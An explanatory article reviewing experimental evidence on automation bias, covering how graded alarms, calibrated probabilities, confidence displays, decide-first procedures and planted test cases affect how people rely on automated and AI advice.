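This should help because people who get a single kind of alarm often answer about as many alarms as they expect to be true, without knowing which ones are. Grades let them answer the alarms that are more likely to be true. Grades might also weaken the cry-wolf effect. According to Wiczorek and colleagues, people may not count a false warning as an error, because a warning means only that there might be a danger. A secretary who keeps finding water bottles in bags that get an amber light may therefore still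 trust the scanner, but may stop opening those bags anyway.

Accounts of the 1988 results differ. Clark and Bustamante write that likelihood alarms improved performance on both the main task and the monitoring task. Wickens and Colcombe write that the alarms had no effect on the main task, which was tracking a target, and helped with monitoring only when tracking was difficult.

### Two, three or four levels

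Wiczorek and colleagues tested how many levels an alarm should have. In their experiment, 44 master's students ran a simulated chemical plant like the one in the cry-wolf experiments. The students did sums while an alarm system classified 100 containers, 30 of which were bad. They had five seconds to decide whether to repair each flagged container and no way to check it. They lost two points for repairing a good container or ignoring a bad one.

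Each student had an alarm with two, three or four levels. All three alarms were equally sensitive and flagged 68 containers, of which about 29 were bad. The four-level alarm displayed the molecular weight as "ok", "potentially too high", "probably too high" or "too high". As in the cry-wolf experiments, the students practised first and then learned how often each signal was right, so the experiment tested how people use predictive values they know.

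| Alarm and signal | Containers flagged | Share that were bad | Containers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two states: red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Three levels: red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Three levels: yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Four levels: red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| Four levels: amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| Four levels: yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Because both mistakes carried the same penalty, the best policy was to repair a container only if it was more likely bad than good. With two states, a red light was right only 43% of the time, so students should have ignored every alert and accepted 29 errors, compared with 39 if they had repaired every flagged container. With three levels, they should have repaired the red containers, two of which were good, and ignored the yellow ones, 15 of which were bad, for a total of 17 errors. With four levels, the best policy would also have produced 17 errors, with two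 at red, six at yellow and nine at amber. Half of the amber containers were bad, so they would have added nine errors whether students repaired or ignored them all.

In theory, then, the fourth level didn't improve the best policy. Yet students made significantly fewer errors with four levels than with three, and fewer with three than with two. Their responses suggest that the extra level brought them closer to that policy. If they chose at random among containers of the same colour, which is all they could do, their responses would have produced about 35 errors with two states, 22 with three levels and 18 with four. The students with three levels lost points by repairing 12 yellow containers, most of which were good. Those with four levels made nearly all their guesses at amber, where guessing didn't lower their score on average.

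Wiczorek and colleagues suggest another explanation, that students reduced the four levels to two by treating yellow like green and amber like red. In that case, a plain red and green light with a higher threshold might have worked just as well, though no group in the experiment had one. It would have flagged 34 containers, 23 of them bad, and a student who obeyed it would have made the same 17 errors. But the students repaired only two-thirds of the amber containers, so either some treated amber like green or many were unsure about it.

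Nearly all the improvement came from fewer needless repairs. The number of misses did not fall significantly, and Wiczorek and colleagues point out that misses are the more dangerous error. By the same calculation, students missed about 13 bad containers with two states, 12 with three levels and nine with four. With about 15 students in each group, a drop of that size could have gone undetected. But the scoring also gave students no particular reason to avoid misses, and following the best policy for the three-level alarm would mean missing 15 bad containers.

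An additional alert level is useful only if it separates cases that deserve different responses, which depends on how bad a miss is. If a miss were twice as bad as a needless repair, a container would be worth repairing if its chance of being bad were above one-third. Counting a needless repair as one unit of harm, the best policies would cause 39 units of harm with two levels, 32 with three and 23 with four, so the fourth level would be useful. If a miss were 20 times as bad, the threshold would be 4.8%, and the operator should respond to all three alarms by repairing the container, including the yellow ones, which have an 18% chance of being bad.

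It could even do harm in that last situation. Students with four levels ignored 33 of the 34 yellow alerts, which was right under their scoring system. If operators did the same in a plant where a miss is 20 times as bad, the mild colour would have encouraged them to ignore about six real dangers in every 100 containers.

In an earlier experiment by Wiczorek and Manzey with the same predictive values, students answered about 70% of alarms from a two-state system, compared with 99% of red alarms and 31% of yellow warnings from a three-level system. The three-level system also left them more attention for their sums, but the 2014 experiment did not find this benefit. Wiczorek and colleagues think this is because students in the 2014 experiment answered only about 55% of the two-state alarms, so a graded alarm could save them less work.

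### When grading fails to help

Clark and Bustamante found that a graded alarm helped when real faults were rare and made no difference when they were common. Their 40 students kept a simulated aircraft level, managed its fuel and decided whether to investigate engine alarms, of which either 10% or 90% were real. The researchers scored how well students told true alarms from false ones, on a scale where answering every alarm earns 0.5. When 10% of alarms were real, the average score was 0.51 with a plain alarm and 0.77 with a graded one. Students were about equally willing to answer either kind, but they chose the right alarms more often with the graded one. Grading made no difference when 90% were real because students answered practically every alarm of either kind.

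In Wickens and Colcombe's cockpit experiments, student pilots got no general benefit from a three-level traffic alert and sometimes did worse with it than with a two-level one. In the first experiment, their tracking error was about 7% higher with three levels. The three-level alert sped up their responses when flying was easy and slowed them down when it was hard, roughly the opposite of the 1988 finding.

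A likely reason is that the amber level gave little information. It came on when another aircraft would pass at three miles, which counted as a conflict, or at four, which did not. Amber was therefore right about half the time, and the pilots had to look at the traffic display anyway. Adding amber also did little to make red more reliable. Red was right 78% of the time with two levels and 81% with three in the first experiment, and 72% and 71% in the second. In the chemical plant, by contrast, adding a level raised the reliability of red from 43% to 88%.

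A graded alarm may also make people more likely to overrule a system that performs better than they do. Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, asked graduate students to find knives, guns, scissors and cutters in X-ray images of bags, 30% of which contained one. An automated aid judged each bag first and was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. Each student used both a plain alarm ("Danger" or "Safe") and a graded one, which added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for uncertain cases.

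With the plain alarm, students did better as the aid improved, but with the graded alarm they did best at 80% and worst at 90%. At 90%, their average d′, which measures how well someone separates dangerous bags from safe ones, was 1.87. The aid alone had a d′ of 2.56, so the students would have done better by always following it. With the plain alarm, they beat the aid by about 11%.

Zhou argues that fine distinctions lose their value when the system is almost always right, and that the extra messages cause stress and confusion. The alarm's settings don't support the first claim. At 90% reliability, the aid made ten errors per 100 bags, and six of them were among the 16 bags marked "Warning" or "Possible safe", so the grades showed the students where most of the errors were. If the result is real, the students used this information badly, perhaps by overruling correct verdicts that the aid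 had marked as uncertain. Zhou estimates that most students' unaided d′ was about 2, so they were worse judges than the 90% aid, at least on average.

The result may be due to chance, however, because each reliability group had only six people. The difference between the plain and graded alarms was statistically significant at 90% reliability, but the fall in performance with the graded alarm from 80% to 90% was not. Zhou also removed a participant for being less accurate than the aid, which is odd because one group's average accuracy was also below the aid's. The study's advice to use graded alarms with less reliable systems has even weaker support. Performance with the two alarms did not differ significantly at 70% or 80% reliability, so the advice depends mostly on which alarm students said they preferred.

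### Probabilities for a decision about ice

A number can distinguish many more cases than three or four colours, and it lets people with different costs apply different limits. Much of the evidence that ordinary people can use such numbers comes from three road-salting experiments that Joslyn and LeClerc published in 2012. In LeClerc and Joslyn (2011), *The Effects of the Use of Uncertainty Estimates on Weather-Related Decision-Making*, participants played the manager of a road maintenance company over 120 trials. In each trial, they saw a forecast of the overnight low and decided whether to pay for salt. If they did not and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a much larger penalty. They learned the actual temperature immediately and were paid real money based on their results.

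Some participants saw only the predicted temperature, while others also saw an estimate of its uncertainty, a recommendation, or both. Those who saw the uncertainty estimate were more likely to salt when they should and to hold back when they shouldn't, and they trusted the forecast more. Those who saw a recommendation but no uncertainty estimate did no better than those who saw only the temperature.

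A single forecast temperature doesn't show the chance of freezing, which the manager needs to decide whether to salt. Suppose salting costs $1,000 and leaving an icy road unsalted costs $6,000. The manager pays for the salt whether or not it freezes, so salting is worthwhile when the chance of freezing is above 1,000/6,000, or about 17%. Now suppose the screen shows a forecast low of 34°F. If 80% of such forecasts are right to within 4°F and their errors follow a normal curve, the chance of 32°F or lower is about 26%. If the errors are twice as large, the chance is about 37%. Salting is worthwhile in both cases, even though the forecast low is above freezing.

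The recommendation should have solved this problem without any arithmetic. If it followed the cost rule, a participant who always obeyed it would have made the best possible decision every night. The advice did not help, which suggests that people often disregarded it. Grounds (2016), in *Communicating Weather Uncertainty*, compares the advice to an evacuation warning and notes that the most common mistake in the task was to risk not salting. A go/no-go signal that is correct about the costs can thus fail when people don't follow it because they don't know the reason for it.

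It is less clear whether people need both the number and the advice. LeClerc and Joslyn reported in 2011 that adding advice to the uncertainty estimate did not help further. Grounds writes that decisions improved when advice came with a probability. Both could be true if Grounds is comparing the combination with advice alone. LeClerc and Joslyn later varied how often the advice was a false alarm, in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*. That experiment had 354 students, according to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*.

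In three further studies with the salting task, Grounds found that people who were better with numbers made better decisions when the forecast included a probability. But including the probability did not make any group's decisions substantially worse, so poor numeracy is not a strong reason to leave it out.

These results seem to conflict with the experiments on belief digitization, in which people who knew the odds of two possibilities still ignored the less likely one. But the tasks differ, because the road manager sees the probability of the event that matters, freezing, and doesn't have to combine it with other probabilities. Participants also saw the outcome after every decision, so they could learn what the numbers meant.

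Parmar and Thomas (2020), in *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, analysed the choices of 324 students who judged from weather radar images whether a flight route was safe. Three of the four groups also saw a calculated probability that the aircraft would come within 20 nautical miles of hazardous weather in the next 45 minutes. Students used this probability and made better decisions with it.

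Such a risk is hard to judge unaided because small chances accumulate. If every five minutes of the flight carried an independent 5% chance of meeting a storm, the chance of meeting at least one in 45 minutes would be

1 − 0.95⁹ = 37%.

Real storm cells don't move independently, so the calculation is harder than this. That is a good reason to let a computer do it and display the total.

### Which number to show

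A manufacturer who wants to be open about errors can easily publish the wrong percentages. Du and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this with 60 students who steadied a simulated swarm of drones and looked for people in the drones' photographs. An automated detector called out "Danger" when it found someone. The students could see only one task at a time, so they had to stop steadying the swarm to check the photographs.

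Each group of students knew something different about the detector. One group knew its predictive values, another its hit rate and correct rejection rate, and another its overall accuracy. Everyone used a weaker and a stronger detector. The figures for the weaker one show how misleading the choice can be:

| What students were told about the weaker detector | Figures | Silent signals they accepted without checking |
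|---|---|---|
| Predictive values | 54% of alerts and 92% of silences are right | 84% |
| Overall accuracy | 74% of all verdicts are right | 47% |
| Hit and correct rejection rates | It detects 87% of people and stays silent for 69% of empty scenes | 38% |

When students heard no alert, there was nobody in the photograph 92% of the time. A student who mistakes the correct rejection rate, 69%, for this figure will check far too often. Students who knew the hit and correct rejection rates got the lowest combined scores, mainly because they steered worse. They found people in the photographs about as accurately as the others did.

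Showing predictive values had a narrower benefit than the advice to show them might suggest. Students given predictive values did not score significantly better overall than students who knew only the overall accuracy, and the three groups did not differ significantly in how often they obeyed an alert without checking. Du and colleagues also treat 92% reliance as the ideal when silence is right 92% of the time, but this is the same wasteful matching of reliance to reliability that people show with alarms.

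Predictive values are also harder to supply than hit rates. They depend on how common the danger is, so the manufacturer can't print one figure that applies to every building. Somebody has to estimate the base rate for each building and update the estimate when the rate changes.

### Showing how sure the system is this time

A predictive value describes all the red lights together, whereas a confidence display changes from case to case. In 2006, McGuirl and Sarter gave pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft a graph of the aid's changing confidence in its diagnosis. Pilots who saw the graph showed less automation bias than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability, according to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024).

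Many of the pilots, however, followed a crude rule of rejecting the advice whenever confidence was low. Low confidence doesn't mean the advice is wrong. If the ice must be on either the wings or the tail and the aid gives a 60% chance that it is on the tail, a pilot who automatically rejects its advice and chooses the wings will be wrong 60% of the time. The pilot should look for other signs and, if there are none, follow the aid.

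Tatasciore and colleagues found no overall benefit from confidence labels in their own experiment. Their 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each mission, with advice that was right 75% of the time. About half the students saw the advice labeled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". They knew that these labels meant the advice had a 90% or 60% chance of being right, and it was right that often.

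The students did use the labels, rejecting 74% of the wrong advice when the system was somewhat confident and 64% when it was highly confident. But they also rejected slightly more of the right advice when confidence was lower. Based on the published averages, students with the labels chose the right vehicle about 85% of the time, compared with 84% for those without.

The labels could have improved the students' accuracy only slightly. Highly confident advice was right 90% of the time, and students already chose correctly on about 88% of the missions where they received it. On the other missions, they were right about 82% of the time, far better than the 60% they would have got by following the advice. If they had accepted all the highly confident advice unchecked and judged the rest as they did, they would have been right about 86% of the time overall. The labels could still have saved time,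 but they did not make the students faster on average either.

Showing how the system had reached its advice worked better. In another part of the experiment, students could see on a graph which factors the system had used and how it had scored each vehicle. This raised their d′ from 1.81 to 2.15 and made their correct decisions about a second faster. A factor missing from the graph was direct evidence of a mistake, whereas the label "somewhat confident" indicated only that mistakes were more common. However, the benefit came mostly from accepting more right advice, and the students became no better at rejecting wrong advice.

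Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared probabilities with other kinds of help on two types of puzzle in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. One group of 100 students chose the missing panel in a pattern of shapes, and another 80 answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The researchers chose puzzles on which the AI was right six times out of ten, and randomly assigned 20 students to each kind of help.

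| Share of puzzles students solved | Shapes | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24.6% | not tested |
| AI's answer with its probabilities | 60.5% | 47.0% |
| Other kinds of AI help, including the answer alone | 53.5% or more | 48.5% to 72.5% |

On the shapes, all the AI help was useful, and showing the probabilities had no statistically significant advantage over showing the answer alone. On the logic questions, students who saw the probabilities scored below the 60% they would have earned by copying the AI. They rejected 45% of its correct answers and corrected only 35% of its wrong ones.

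Students scored highest on the logic questions, 72.5%, when they saw a short explanation written by the AI, ChatGPT-5. They could compare its reasoning with the text of the question. Explanations helped much less with the shapes, perhaps because a written argument about a visual pattern is hard to check. Students who saw explanations corrected only 16% of the AI's errors on the shapes, compared with 38% for students who saw probabilities, though this difference could be due to chance.

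The probabilities for the shapes contained information that students failed to use. Cohen and colleagues calculated that 69.5% of the puzzles would have been solved if the AI's answer had counted whenever its top probability was more than ten percentage points ahead of the next, and the student's answer had counted otherwise. This is only a calculation from 20 students and ten puzzles, but it suggests that a system can sometimes make better use of its own uncertainty than the person who sees it on the screen.

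### Why the number must be calibrated

The probabilities in that study were not calibrated, meaning nobody had adjusted them to match how often the AI was right. For the shapes, the program converted its internal scores into eight numbers that added up to 100%, which does not ensure that they match any real frequency. For the logic questions, the researchers asked ChatGPT-5 how confident it was in each option, and it often gave a very high figure for a wrong answer.

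An operator who correctly weighs misses against needless searches can still make the wrong decision if the displayed probabilities are inaccurate. Suppose the school's tablet shows a 3% chance of a weapon for each of 1,000 bags, but 100 of them actually contain one. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless search, a bag should be opened only if the chance exceeds 4.8%, so the secretary opens none. Counting each needless search as one unit of harm, the missed weapons cause 2,000 units, whereas opening every bag would have caused 900. If the tablet had shown only a red light, the secretary might have opened the bags out of habit.

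Testing calibration means grouping cases by stated probability and counting how often the danger was real in each group. This takes a lot of data when the probability is low. If 1% of the bags marked 1% contain a weapon, the school would have to open about 1,000 of them to find ten.

A probability that is calibrated in one place can also be wrong in another. In the earlier example, a red light meant an 83% chance of a weapon where 20% of bags were dangerous, but only 16% where 1% were. A tablet set up for the first building would still show 83% in the second. The correction is simple when someone knows both base rates and the scanner's error rates stay the same. The odds in the first building are 19 to 4. Multiplying them by the ratio of the two starting odds gives

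(19/4) × (1/99) / (1/4) = 19/99,

which is 16%.

Calibration alone doesn't make a probability useful. If half of all routes meet a storm, a tool that shows 50% for every route is perfectly calibrated and no help at all. Parmar and Thomas therefore measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is the average of

(stated probability − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and the tool that always shows 50% scores 0.25. Their three versions scored 0.17, 0.09 and 0.04, and they considered 0.17 typical of what weather forecasting could then achieve.

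A good Brier score doesn't guarantee calibration either. A tool that showed 70% for every dangerous route and 30% for every safe one would score 0.09. It would separate the routes perfectly, but its probabilities would be wrong. Routes marked 70% would always be dangerous, so a pilot who accepted any risk below 75% would take every dangerous route.

Even a well-calibrated number can't expose every error, because calibration is measured over groups of cases. If the tablet shows 0.1% for each of 10,000 bags and ten of them contain weapons, it is perfectly calibrated, but nothing on the screen distinguishes those ten from the rest. A system can also be confidently wrong about something unlike its training examples. If the scanner's model had no ceramic knives in its training data, it may score one as low as a ruler and report a 0.1% chance of a weapon.

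The confidence figure usually comes from the same sensor and model as the verdict, so a faulty sensor or model can corrupt both. Like the Patriot crew's query to the Tornado's broken equipment, the figure isn't an independent check. Cohen and colleagues conclude that information about uncertainty can't reveal all failures, and that people may need explanations or other evidence to find the rest. The secretary might recognise the outline of the ceramic blade in the X-ray image, but has little reason to look for it after seeing a reading of 0.1%.

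## Procedures and training that make people check

In the simulated flight task, Skitka tried adding a second person, ordering students to check, and displaying a reminder to check. None of these reduced the number of wrong instructions the students followed. For a school worried about the ceramic knife, the equivalents would be putting a second person beside the scanner, ordering the secretary to look at every X-ray image, or printing "Check the image" under every light.

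### A second person, an order and a prompt

The experiment had 144 students: 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot used the joystick and pressed the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the map and gauges while working through up to 75 multiplication problems. The automated aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Skitka gave the crews three kinds of training, and half of them saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

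| What the crews learned | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the map and gauges | 3.84 |
| They must check it | 3.31 |
| They must check it, and people tend to make omission and commission errors | 2.59 |

Skitka concludes that only teaching people about the two kinds of error helped. The teaching cut the average number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 to 2.59, or from 64% to 43%, which is a good result for a short talk. If each group had 32 crews, the published averages and spreads support that difference. The smaller differences between the group ordered to check and each of the other two could be chance, so the order may have helped too. Skitka does not report whether the students who heard the talk also ignored more correct instructions.

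Nothing changed the number of omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. A likely reason is that an on-screen instruction shows people when to check and which gauge to look at. When the aid gives no prompt, they can catch its mistake only by constantly scanning everything while also operating a joystick.

More surprisingly, a second person didn't help. Crews followed 54% of the wrong instructions on average. If two people each missed 54%, checked independently and could each stop a mistake, only 29% (0.54²) would get through. But both students saw the same instruction, each could leave the checking to the other (which psychologists call social loafing), and the co-pilot also had sums to do.

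The prompt failed for a different reason. "Verify" appeared beside every instruction, so it didn't help operators tell which ones were wrong. Suppose instead that 6% of instructions are wrong, and a prompt appears with 80% of the wrong ones but only 20% of the right ones. By Bayes' rule, an instruction with the prompt then has about a 20% chance of being wrong. A permanent prompt can still remind someone to check, but at the same 6% error rate, they will see it beside about sixteen right instructions for every wrong one and soon learn that checking seldom finds an error.

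Reviewers are pessimistic about all such measures. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* states that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* lists teaching, prompts and exposure to failures among remedies that have had little success. But teaching can still reduce the bias without eliminating it, as in Skitka's study, where it prevented about a third of the commission errors.

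### How to tell whether a remedy works

A remedy should make operators follow wrong advice less often without making them reject right advice more often, so a study needs to measure both. Counting only commission errors (following wrong advice) is not enough, because an operator who ignores the machine completely never makes one.

Suppose a program gives 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 900 are right, and a new procedure makes its users more careful:

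| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice followed | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Right advice rejected | 45 of 900 | 108 of 900 |
| Total mistakes | 105 | 138 |
| Correct decisions | 89.5% | 86.2% |

The procedure halves the rate at which people follow wrong advice, but it makes them reject right advice more often. It prevents 30 mistakes of the first kind and causes 63 of the second, so it does good only if following wrong advice is more than 2.1 times as bad as rejecting right advice. With a program that was right 75% of the time, the same changes in the two rates would have prevented about 23 more mistakes than they caused, so a procedure that helps users of a poor system can harm users of a good one.

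*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses signal detection theory to separate two things a remedy might change: people's ability to tell right advice from wrong, measured by d′, and their general readiness to take advice. In the invented example, d′ rises from 1.39 to 1.70, so users judge the advice better, but they make more mistakes because they also become too suspicious of a program that is right nine times in ten.

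It helps to record people's own answers before they see the advice. If they already agreed with it, you can't tell from their final answer how they use advice. This was the problem with the West Point cadets' figures. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies and classed the effects of interventions on appropriate reliance as positive in seven, negative in five and without explicit effect in six.

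### Letting trainees see the machine fail

People who have only been told that a machine can fail may not expect it to fail when they use it. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether experiencing failures in training works better than a warning alone. They trained 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that announced and diagnosed faults. They told all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it also missed two of the ten faults during training.

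In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly nine times and then missed a fault. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed it too, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses. The second group did more work to achieve this, calling up 19 readings a minute when the aid was silent, about a third more than the first group's 14.

The lesson did not carry over to the aid's other mistakes. Its final diagnosis was wrong, and 74% of the students acted on it, with no difference between the groups. An earlier experiment by Manzey and other colleagues had found the reverse. Students who met wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. So a school that trained its secretary only with water bottles that set off a red light should not expect the secretary to take more care with green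 lights.

Even training with well-chosen failures won't help everyone. Of the students who acted on the wrong diagnosis, 20% had first looked at every reading they needed to see that it was wrong.

### Making people answerable

People who expect to answer for a decision have a reason to examine it, but the evidence that accountability reduces automation bias is mixed. Imposing accountability made no significant difference to the pilots Mosier and colleagues tested. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites another flight simulation in which responsibility for overall performance or for accurate decisions reduced the bias.

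Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, gave 96 doctors ten written cases each. The doctors made a diagnosis, saw ChatGPT's, and could change their own if the two differed. Doctors told they bore full responsibility got 59.6% of final diagnoses right, and a control group got 59.2%. Doctors told they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers got 49.6%, though that drop could be due to chance. A fourth group, which saw a reminder of responsibility only when their diagnosis differed from the AI's, got 71.7%.

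This fits the argument about prompts, since disagreement between doctor and AI is a sign that at least one of them is wrong. But it may not show that the doctors caught more of the AI's errors. The group with the selective reminder changed its diagnoses more often than the control group, so it may have improved by accepting more of the AI's correct advice. The reminder also never appeared when doctor and AI made the same mistake. Each group had only 24 doctors, and Liu and Wu warn that the effect could wear off as people get used to the reminder.

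Raising the stakes for accuracy only partly offsets the harm done by bad advice. In an experiment with 863 people reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), AI advice lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points when the stakes were lower and by 11 when they were higher. It also made people about 30 percentage points less likely to withhold judgement, and raising the stakes did not significantly change this effect.

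Accountability can also push people towards the wrong kind of caution. A secretary has an incentive to search every bag if the school blames them only for missed weapons, or to search none if it blames them only for queues.

### Deciding before the machine's verdict appears

When a procedure has people form their own view first, they can compare it with the machine's answer. Researchers call such procedures cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick acceptance and make people think. In the best-known experiment, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but on a quarter of the meals it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate.

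Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others had to answer first, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds. The researchers analysed the three forcing procedures together, and found no significant differences among them. The last row of this table is a calculation from the others:

| Choice of ingredient to remove | Suggestion at once | Forcing procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% |
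| Right when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% |
| Right on all meals | 56% | 57% |
| Right when the AI was right | about 72% | about 67% |

The procedures made people more accurate when the AI was wrong, but overall accuracy hardly changed. This is probably because, as the last row suggests, people lost nearly as much accuracy on the AI's good suggestions as they gained on its bad ones. Even with the procedures, people did worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people without any AI, who were right on 49% of them.

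*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that the procedures that reduce overreliance most are often frustrating to use. Buçinca and colleagues' participants rated the forcing versions as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64, but didn't like them significantly less. The people who trusted and liked the system most tended to do worst when it was wrong, so a company that chose a design by asking users which they preferred could easily pick the more dangerous one.

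Newer studies suggest that people who decide first become hard to persuade. Berger and colleagues analysed ten datasets containing over 41,000 judgements on skin cancer, faked videos, hotel reviews and other subjects. When the AI's advice contradicted them, people mostly kept their own answer, whether or not it was right. They kept right answers 80% of the time and gave up wrong ones only 34% of the time. These averages give a d′ (a measure of how well people told good advice from bad) of about 0.43, which is very low.

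In a smaller experiment by Cohen and colleagues, people were similarly reluctant to change their answers. The 27 participants solved shape puzzles and then saw an AI's answer, after reading that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 37% to only 50%. The more confident they had been at first, the less likely they were to accept a conflicting answer. An explanation from the AI then made them more confident but no more accurate.

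*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested whether it matters if doctors see an AI's analysis before or after giving their own. The 27 doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average, and the 43 who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored about nine points higher. Doctors without AI averaged 75% overall. Since the AI alone scored 87%, the trial mainly tested how well doctors use good advice, and it provides little evidence of how they would handle bad advice.

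Deciding first took these doctors 688 seconds per case instead of 631, a difference that could also be due to chance. Without the six who departed from the instructions, it took 723 seconds, a statistically significant increase. Nearly everyone in both groups enjoyed using the system. Patients may prefer doctors to decide first. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, people's aversion to diagnostic AI disappeared if the doctor had formed an independent assessment before looking at the AI's.

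Everett and colleagues also found a fault in their own procedure. The AI was supposed to list its diagnoses independently, but when doctors went first, it received their answers along with the case. In a sample of 29 such cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An AI that repeats a doctor's mistake can't correct it, so the doctor and the AI should each answer before being shown the other's answer.

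Forcing procedures don't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three such procedures failed to reduce bias in judgements about psychiatric patients' risk of violence, especially among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Timing may also matter. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), a ten-second pause after the AI's recommendation reduced overreliance and improved decisions when it appeared only for users who had just rated their trust above 8 out of 10.

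### A second person who has not seen the verdict

Berger and colleagues propose having the person and the AI each judge the case without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, also without AI advice, breaks the tie. In a simulation that combined answers people had already given, this procedure was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received AI advice.

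The gain came from cases in which the AI was right and the first person was wrong. Tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of these cases, while only 34% of people changed their own minds. But tiebreakers rejected the AI's wrong answers only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people defending their own answers. People and machines tend to get the same difficult cases wrong.

It is worth comparing this with simply believing the machine. Of every 100 cases, the person and the AI disagreed in about 34, and the AI was right in 21 of those. Tiebreakers would have got

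0.71 × 21 + 0.47 × 13 = 21

of them right as well. On these averages, the second person adds nothing to the accuracy of an AI that decides alone, although in some of the ten tasks they did. An organisation that needs a human decision for legal or ethical reasons still has cause to prefer the tiebreaker to ordinary advice. It pays for a second opinion in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task.

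This also suggests why Skitka's co-pilots were not an effective check. They watched the same screen and read the same instruction, so they could be misled in the same way at the same time.

### Evidence that takes seconds to check

People are more likely to check when checking is easy. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 participants in which an AI's explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. That would explain why Cohen and colleagues found that explanations helped more with logic questions than with patterns of shapes. In the simulated chemical plant, the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared once students could check an alarm quickly.

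An explanation comes from the same machine that gave the answer, though, and can persuade people that a wrong answer is right, so showing them the raw evidence is safer. If a tablet shows the X-ray image beside the red light, the secretary can see that the object is a water bottle, whereas a caption reading "dense metal object, consistent with a blade" might make the bottle look like a weapon.

In the earlier example of 10,000 bags, looking at the images for the 590 red lights takes little time. Looking at the 9,410 green ones at five seconds each would take 13 hours, and there are only five weapons to find among them. In a school with 500 bags a day, that is about 40 minutes every day for four weeks. Showing people the evidence also doesn't guarantee that they take it in. The pathologists, for example, had the tissue in front of them throughout.

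### Planted test cases

A supervisor can add known cases to the work. Airport X-ray software, for instance, can add pictures of fake weapons to the images of real bags. If the school planted 20 knives among the green-lit bags, the secretary would have 25 dangerous items to find instead of five. The share of green-lit bags containing one would rise from 1 in 1,900 to 1 in 377, which is still rare.

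The nearest evidence is an experiment by Bahner and colleagues, in which 80% of the students who had only heard a warning overlooked the aid's first miss, but only 22% overlooked its second. This suggests that one failure during the work itself can make people watchful. The experiment ended soon afterwards, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts. It also doesn't show whether planted failures have the same effect.

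Planted cases also let a school estimate how often its staff miss a weapon. Real misses usually go unnoticed, so the school can't count them, but it can count how many of its fake knives get through. The estimate is rough. A secretary who finds 12 of 20 fake knives has a detection rate of 60% on the test, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

The tests must include false red lights as well as false green ones, or the secretary could pass by being suspicious of everything. The secretary might also see a real knife and assume it is a test, so the software should reveal a planted case only after the secretary has responded to it.

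### Rebuilding an approval screen

Suppose an accounts clerk approves 200 supplier payments a day. A program checks each payment for fraud and shows it as green or red, above the words "Please verify before approving". The clerk can press "Approve", or press "Hold" and type a reason. The company could redesign the screen as follows.

1. **Show the evidence.** The screen puts the account number on the invoice beside the one the company last paid, so the clerk can compare them at a glance. The experiments on easy verification support this. The numbers should come directly from the company's records, because a fault in the fraud program could otherwise corrupt both the light and the evidence. That precaution rests on the Patriot case and not on an experiment.

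2. **Hide the light on large payments until the clerk has chosen.** Buçinca and colleagues' results suggest that the clerk will follow fewer wrong lights but also reject more right ones. Limiting the rule to large payments, where a missed fraud costs most, has no experiment behind it, only the arithmetic of costs.

3. **Send disagreements on large payments to a second clerk, who sees neither answer.** Berger and colleagues' simulation supports this, but it used recorded judgements and not a working office.

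4. **Replace the permanent reminder with one that appears when there is a reason for doubt.** Liu and Wu's trial supports a reminder triggered by disagreement. So does *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, in which 72 doctors received advice from ChatGPT, half of it deliberately wrong. Those who also saw its general accuracy score, with a rating and traffic light for each case based on three other language models, scored 7.6 points higher. For small payments, the company might use a changed account number as the trigger. This is a guess, and no experiment supports it.

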